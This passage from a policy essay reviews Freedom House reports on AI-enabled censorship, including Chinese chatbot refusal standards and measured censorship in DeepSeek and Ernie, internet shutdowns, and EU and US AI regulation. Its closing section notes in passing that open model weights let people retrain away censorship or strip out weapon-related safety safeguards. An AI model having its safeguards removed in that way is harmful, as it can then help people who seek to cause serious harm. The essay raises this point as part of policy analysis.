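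The count covers legal requirements, so it doesn't measure how many lawful posts the filters deleted. Outside researchers were also losing ways to find out. After Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company stopped reporting government removal orders to Lumen, a public database.

### India and the BBC documentary

The essay's most detailed example is from India, where the government ordered YouTube and Twitter in early 2023 to restrict access to a BBC documentary about Prime Minister Narendra Modi and the communal violence in Gujarat while he was the state's chief minister. According to Freedom House, India's IT Rules then required both platforms to scan for further posts sharing the film. TIME quotes Funk as saying that they had to remove "every single post" mentioning it without another order, which she called "censorship in perpetuity."

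The 2021 rules don't go that far. They say large platforms "shall endeavour" to use automated tools against depictions of rape and child sexual abuse, and against material "exactly identical" to material already removed under an order. A second upload of the film might qualify, but a post discussing it would not. The rules also call for human oversight of the tools.

The government got something close to what Funk described by asking for it. An official said at the time that YouTube had instructions to block any new uploads of the film, and that Twitter had instructions to find and block tweets linking to it on other sites. The case is good evidence that a single order can lead to continuing censorship, but weaker evidence that the rule on automation was responsible.

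Rules that India introduced in February 2026 reinforce the report's point about deadlines. They require platforms to label AI-generated content, which Vesteinsson considers a positive step in itself, but they also cut the time for removing material flagged by the authorities from 36 hours to three. A company can hardly consult a lawyer in three hours about whether a satirical video is legal, so it has a strong incentive to delete the video without checking.

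### Rules for Chinese chatbots

Chatbots posed a different problem for authoritarian governments because they could summarize censored material for anyone who asked. ChatGPT was trained on text from across the global internet, including much that China's censors would have removed. In February 2023, Chinese regulators told the technology companies Tencent and Ant Group not to offer access to ChatGPT. Apple removed more than 100 similar apps from its Chinese app store.

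China also wanted chatbots of its own, so it regulated their training data and output. Developers have to promote "core socialist values" and keep out content that the Communist Party considers undesirable. According to the essay, they also have to "ensure" the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data, but that wording comes from a draft from April 2023. The final rules, in force since that August, require "effective measures" to improve those qualities, which is easier to comply with.

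A model can pick up censorship from its training data without any instruction to censor. In a 2021 study, Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts trained one language model on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopedia, and another on the Chinese Wikipedia. The model trained on Baidu Baike associated words such as "democracy" with more negative terms.

Chinese regulators put the principles into practice in a technical standard from February 2024. Developers may not train on a source if more than 5 percent of the material sampled from it is illegal or harmful, which includes political content such as calls to overthrow the socialist system. They must also keep a bank of at least 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95 percent of those it gets in a test. But it also fails if it refuses more than 5 percent of a second set, which includes acceptable questions about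 China's political system and history. Regulators evidently want chatbots to give approved answers about politics rather than refuse every political question.

### Measuring the censorship

Freedom House's evidence in 2023 was mainly examples, such as Baidu's chatbot Ernie refusing to answer questions about Tiananmen Square. Researchers have since measured the effect more systematically.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model refused to answer 36 percent of the time and Ernie 32 percent, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused less than 3 percent of the time. When the Chinese models did answer, their answers tended to be shorter and less accurate. The Chinese models were also more censored than the American ones when the questions were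 in English, so a shortage of uncensored Chinese text can't be the whole explanation.

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. The US government has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the finding fits Pan and Xu's results.

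The report's prediction about Chinese chatbots has therefore held up much better than its warning about elections. However, DeepSeek lets anyone download and modify its models, and in February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 retrained to answer questions about subjects censored in China. The retrained version is useful to developers abroad, but not to someone in China using DeepSeek's official app.

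"The Repressive Power of Artificial Intelligence" also predicted that more governments would follow China. In the 2025 edition of Freedom on the Net, which Vesteinsson wrote with Grant Baker, Freedom House described a rush for "AI sovereignty," meaning national control over AI models, data and computing. Russia and Belarus planned a system based on "fundamental and traditional values." Iran announced a national AI platform that could keep working if the country cut itself off from the global internet. In Thailand, where criticizing the monarchy can lead to years in prison, a state agency released a model trained to understand the "Thai context." The concern is reasonable, but most of these examples are plans or announcements, and Freedom House gave no test results showing that the models censor anything.

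The same edition made a more modest claim about disinformation than in 2023, saying that AI was making influence operations cheaper and more efficient. Before Ghana's election in December 2024, for instance, a network of bots used ChatGPT to write posts supporting the governing party.

### Blocks, shutdowns and new AI laws

"The Repressive Power of Artificial Intelligence" attributed only part of online censorship to AI. Freedom House counted 22 countries with rules on automated moderation, but in the same year a record 41 governments simply blocked websites with political, social or religious content, and at least 16 restricted internet connections. Iran had one of the most advanced censorship systems in the world, but the protests that followed Jina Mahsa Amini's death in custody in September 2022 overwhelmed it, and the authorities cut off internet service. The authors expected this to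 happen elsewhere, because filters struggle with a sudden surge of unfamiliar posts.

Events since then support them, including restrictions on internet access in Iran that did not depend on AI. In early 2026, Iran shut down the internet for 20 days during another wave of protests. After the United States and Israel attacked in February, it shut the internet down again for about 88 days, the longest nationwide shutdown Freedom House has recorded. By May, providers were selling access to the global internet for five times the normal price to customers who agreed to be monitored.

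In the 2026 edition, Vesteinsson wrote less about governments using AI than about governments regulating it. He approved of some of the new laws, including a British one against making sexual images of people without their consent. But in the Mexican state of San Luis Potosí, legislators banned the unauthorized use of AI to imitate a person's face or voice, as well as deliberate disinformation made with AI. Although the law had an exception for journalism, the authorities used it in May 2026 to arrest two online journalists, apparently for covering a video in which gang members accused the governor of corruption. The governor said the video was made with AI.

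## Recommendations for regulating platforms and AI, and what became of them

Each edition of Freedom on the Net gives advice to governments and companies. In 2018, one recommendation dealt with AI. By 2023, Shahbaz and his coauthors wanted binding laws on it. In the years between, they had watched dozens of governments regulate technology companies, often to gain more control over what people said online, so their later advice deals as much with how to regulate as with whether to.

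### Sanctions and export limits (2018)

Shahbaz made six recommendations to policymakers in "The Rise of Digital Authoritarianism." In the one on AI, he asked governments to study how their national AI strategies might affect rights such as privacy and free expression, and to publish the results. He asked companies to do similar human rights impact assessments before entering new markets, and told them to stay out of countries where they knew they would have to violate human rights.

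Shahbaz's toughest proposals targeted companies that supplied repressive governments. He wanted democracies to freeze the assets of foreign firms that knowingly provided surveillance systems for crackdowns like the one in Xinjiang. The United States could already do this under the Global Magnitsky Act, which allows sanctions on foreigners for human rights abuses.

He also wanted Congress to revive the Global Online Freedom Act, which members had introduced in every Congress from 2006 to 2014 but never passed. The bill would have required the State Department to list countries that restrict the internet, and barred American companies from exporting censorship or surveillance tools to them. It would also have required internet companies operating in those countries to disclose what they were doing to protect users' rights.

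The act did not become law, and it would have left Chinese suppliers free to take over any business that American firms lost. The US government used narrower tools. In October 2019 the Commerce Department put Hikvision, Yitu and other Chinese companies on its Entity List over abuses in Xinjiang, and it added CloudWalk in 2020. The list limits what American firms can sell to a company, but it doesn't freeze the company's assets or stop it from selling cameras to Zimbabwe. The Treasury came closer to Shahbaz's idea in March 2024, when it froze the American assets of the spyware group Intellexa and its founder. In December 2025 it lifted the sanctions on three people linked to the group.

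### Which platform rules protect users (2021)

Three years later, Shahbaz and Funk (2021) found in *The Global Drive to Control Big Tech* that 48 of 70 governments had taken legal or administrative action against technology companies in the previous year. At least 24 countries passed or announced rules on online content, 38 pursued changes to how companies handle user data, and 21 took action on competition.

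Shahbaz and Funk thought some regulation was overdue. They blamed America's hands-off approach for allowing data exploitation and authoritarian manipulation. But many of the new laws made companies carry out the state's censorship and surveillance without giving users any new rights.

Laws on the same subject can protect users or strengthen state control. Ecuador and Egypt both adopted data protection laws and created agencies to enforce them. Ecuador's law let people see, correct and delete the information companies held about them, but Egypt put security and intelligence officials on its agency's board. Competition law was also open to abuse. Russia opened an antitrust case against Google while demanding that the company's subsidiary YouTube remove posts by opposition activists.

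Shahbaz and Funk argued that under a good content law, a court rules on what is illegal, platforms publish reports on what they remove, and users receive an explanation and can appeal. A bipartisan US bill met most of these conditions. It gave platforms four days to remove material once a court had found it illegal, but Congress never passed it. Turkey's law, by contrast, gave large platforms 48 hours to remove "offensive" posts after a complaint. Companies that refused to store data in Turkey could have their bandwidth cut by up to 90 percent.

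In a newspaper article about the report, Shahbaz and Funk wrote that regulation "is not a panacea," though they thought well-designed rules could help the internet empower people.

### The splitting of the internet (2022)

Shahbaz, Funk and Vesteinsson (2022), in *Countering an Authoritarian Overhaul of the Internet*, found that 47 of 70 governments had limited access to information from abroad, most by blocking foreign websites or platforms. At least seven, all authoritarian, were also trying to centralize control of their countries' networks to make them easier to cut off from the rest of the world.

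Limits on sending personal data abroad were a less obvious cause. At least 23 countries had passed or proposed them, including democracies that wanted to protect privacy. Some governments borrowed the language of the EU's privacy law for their own rules but exempted themselves, a practice the report calls "data washing." The United Arab Emirates, for example, restricted companies' use of personal data but did not apply the same safeguards to state agencies.

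Shahbaz and colleagues also criticized the EU. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the EU ordered internet providers to block the websites of the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik. In the report, they accepted that the sites spread falsehoods and that human rights law allows some limits on speech during armed conflict. But they objected that the EU blocked everything on the sites, whether or not it concerned the war, and set no clear end date. Other governments could cite that precedent to justify blocking a foreign broadcaster.

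The most hopeful finding was a fall in the number of countries with internet shutdowns, from 22 in the 2020 edition to 14 in 2022. Shahbaz and his colleagues credited lawsuits, research on the economic cost, and campaigns before elections. Kenya's government promised to keep the internet on during the August 2022 vote and did. The number rose to at least 16 the following year, and Iran's long shutdowns in 2026 show that such campaigns can do little when a government is fighting for survival. They probably work best where courts are independent or leaders care about their reputation abroad.

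### The case for binding AI rules (2023)

In 2023 Funk, Shahbaz and Vesteinsson applied this experience to AI, shortly after seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. They considered self-regulation a reasonable start but wanted Congress to turn the principles into law.

They based their argument on events at social media companies. Freedom House described how X, formerly Twitter, dismissed regional experts and specialists in human rights and in trust and safety after Elon Musk bought it in October 2022. X also started charging for the data connection that outside researchers used to study the platform. Layoffs at Meta, Google, Microsoft, Snap and Amazon's Twitch also cut teams working on subjects such as elections, AI ethics and content moderation.

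Companies seemed to be counting on AI to do the work of the people they had fired. OpenAI had proposed using ChatGPT to moderate posts and help write moderation rules. The authors welcomed software that could spare human reviewers from disturbing material, but did not trust it to write policy, which requires knowledge of local politics and language.

The layoffs are good evidence that a voluntary safeguard can disappear when a company changes owners or needs to save money. They are weaker evidence of harm, because AI-generated disinformation mattered little in the 2024 elections.

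The proposed rules would require a company or agency to assess a risky AI system's effects on human rights, and have independent auditors check the system, before using it. People would be told when an automated system was making decisions about them and get an explanation they could understand. They could ask for a human to review a decision, and appeal if they thought the system had discriminated against them.

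Freedom House also asked Congress for a privacy law based on two principles. Under data minimization, a company may collect only the personal information it needs for a specific purpose. Under purpose limitation, it can't later use that information for something else. Together they would restrict the common practice of gathering personal data from the web to train AI models.

The recommendations called for AI-generated media to carry labels secured by a cryptographic signature. The software that makes an image attaches a signed record of its origin, and other software can check whether anyone has altered it. This helps with images from companies that cooperate, but a propagandist can lose the record by taking a screenshot or use a model that never adds one.

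Freedom House considered some uses of AI too dangerous to allow even with safeguards. It wanted the EU's AI Act, then under negotiation, to prohibit facial recognition, real-time biometric identification and "predictive policing," in which software forecasts who will commit crimes or where.

### What happened to the requests

The table compares the most specific requests with what followed, as of December 2026 in Europe and the end of 2025 in the United States.

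| Request in 2023 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| EU ban on facial recognition and predictive policing | Partial bans, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| EU labels for AI-generated media | In force since August 2026; older systems had until December 2 to add machine-readable marks |
| EU rights assessments for risky AI | Adopted, but postponed to December 2027 |
| US executive order protecting rights | Biden signed one in October 2023; Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
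| Federal Election Commission ban on deceptive AI in campaign ads | No new rule; in September 2024 the commission said its existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation covered AI |
| Reform or repeal of Section 702 surveillance | Renewed in April 2024 for two years, with some new limits |
| Comprehensive federal privacy law | None; the main bills of 2022 and 2024 never reached a floor vote |

Europe adopted more of the recommendations, but its bans are much narrower than the ones Freedom House asked for. According to the European Commission, member states can let police use live facial recognition in public to look for missing people, prevent attacks or investigate any of 16 serious crimes. A court or independent authority normally has to approve it first. With authorization, police can also run facial recognition on recorded footage of people under investigation, which could let them identify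 protesters from video after a demonstration. The ban on predictive policing covers only predictions about individuals based solely on profiling. Systems built exclusively for national security are exempt from the AI Act.

The labeling rules are closer to the original request. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a duty to label deepfakes and put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. More than 180 organizations have signed a code of practice on how to label and mark this content. Systems on the market before August had until December 2 to add the marks (European Commission, 2026).

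Public bodies and some private firms, such as those that use AI to price life insurance, will have to assess how a high-risk AI system affects fundamental rights before they first use it. The EU postponed this duty and the other high-risk rules through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), signed in July. The European Commission had proposed more time because the technical standards companies need to comply were late. The same reform added a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, which the Commission says applies from December 2, 2026. The 2023 essay described how such images were used to discredit women, including the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub.

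American protections were easier to undo because they rested on an order from Biden, so Freedom House was right to have asked for a law as well. The order led to a 2024 instruction that required federal agencies to assess AI systems affecting people's rights and to give people a way to appeal. The Trump administration replaced it in April 2025 but kept impact assessments, human oversight and appeals for "high-impact" uses.

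Section 702 lets the government collect the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, and the government also collects many Americans' messages in the process. In 2024 a House amendment to require a warrant to search for Americans in that data failed in a 212–212 tie.

### Did the report influence these decisions?

The dates suggest that Freedom House was mostly supporting proposals that already existed, so a match between its recommendations and later outcomes doesn't show that one caused the other. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, included limits on live facial recognition and a duty to disclose deepfakes. The European Parliament added limits on predictive policing and a requirement for rights assessments in June 2023, four months before Freedom House's report came out. By then, the White House was also preparing its order, and the Federal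 Election Commission had asked for public comments on AI in campaign ads.

Advocates can still help keep a proposal from being dropped during negotiations, but that influence is hard to trace. In March 2022, Freedom House and more than 35 other groups and experts warned Biden that sanctions could cut Russians and Belarusians off from the internet. Weeks later, the Treasury exempted telecommunications services. The timing makes it plausible that the warning had some influence, though the whole coalition would share the credit, and the exemption did not concern AI.

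Freedom House writes on its *Policy Recommendations* page that implementation of its advice has "lagged behind rhetoric" during 15 years of declining internet freedom.

### Can governments use the rules to censor?

Germany's Network Enforcement Act, which took full effect in 2018, required large platforms to remove "manifestly unlawful" posts within 24 hours of a complaint, without a court ruling, and threatened fines of up to 50 million euros. Shahbaz and Funk reported that authoritarian governments and declining democracies had copied the law to force the removal of investigative journalism and LGBT+ content. In 2019, Jacob Mchangama and Joelle Fiss of the Danish think tank Justitia counted at least 13 countries that had adopted or proposed similar rules.

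Shahbaz and his co-authors recommended that courts decide what is illegal and that independent regulators enforce the law. They argued that platforms should generally not be liable for what users post, because a company that fears liability deletes too much. But platforms should have to explain how their systems work, let researchers study their data, and offer appeals.

Freedom House saw the EU's Digital Services Act as a promising model, particularly its rules on transparency and access for researchers. But in 2022 Shahbaz and colleagues criticized the act's procedure for reporting illegal posts, which can lead a platform to remove speech before a judge has seen it. They wanted courts to oversee removals and member states to agree on a definition of illegal speech.

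Critics doubt the safeguards for different reasons. Digital rights groups such as Access Now think the AI Act's exceptions give police and security agencies too much freedom. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight and concluded in 2022 that people are largely unable to provide the oversight expected of them. They often defer to the software or override it for bad reasons. If so, a right to human review could make a flawed system look legitimate without correcting its mistakes.

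Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee argued in 2025 that the Digital Services Act was a tool of censorship. In December 2025 the European Commission issued the first fine under the act, 120 million euros against X, for misleading blue check marks, an inadequate archive of advertisements, and barriers to researchers. The fine is a poor example of censorship because none of these violations involved a refusal to delete posts. The committee's worry about the removal of posts is more reasonable, since the act also has rules on illegal content and large platforms may apply one policy worldwide.

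The safeguards also depend on institutions that the worst governments don't have. A right of appeal does little good if the president controls the judge. Written exceptions can fail even in a democracy. In Mexico, authorities in San Luis Potosí arrested journalists under an AI law that exempted journalism.

Legislators need to ask what a government without independent courts could do with each part of a law. Almost any censor could use a 24-hour deadline for deleting posts, but would have much less use for a rule that platforms publish what they have removed and who asked for it. By that test, the transparency rules are the safest of the recommendations, and the rules on removing content need the most caution.

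### Present harms and existential risk

In the 2023 essay, Funk, Shahbaz and Vesteinsson wrote that existential risks from future systems "should not be allowed to overshadow" the damage AI was already doing to internet freedom.

They didn't develop the point, but there is a good case for it. Legislators have limited time, and an activist whom police have identified by facial recognition needs protection now. Existing harms are also easier to study, so rules can respond to actual cases. And since AI often worsens old problems, they could point to remedies that didn't depend on any forecast, such as surveillance reform and privacy law.

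Many people who worry about existential risk reply that governments can work on both. The Center for AI Safety's statement of May 2023, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, called for work on extinction risk "alongside other societal-scale risks." In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about catastrophic risks made participants more worried about them, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which already concerned them more. The experiments measured public opinion, so the two kinds of risk could still compete for a legislature's time.

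The AI Act is some evidence that lawmakers can deal with both concerns, since it requires labels on deepfakes and also requires the developers of the most advanced models to address the risk of losing control of them. The two concerns can also overlap. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord counts a permanent global dystopia as an existential catastrophe, and a regime that used AI to make resistance impossible could bring one about.

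The two goals sometimes conflict, though. Anyone can modify a model whose weights are public, which let Perplexity retrain DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions that China censors. But public weights also let people remove the safeguards that keep a model from helping to build a weapon. Restricting the release of powerful models might reduce that danger, but it would give a few companies and the governments that regulate them more control over what people can ask an AI.
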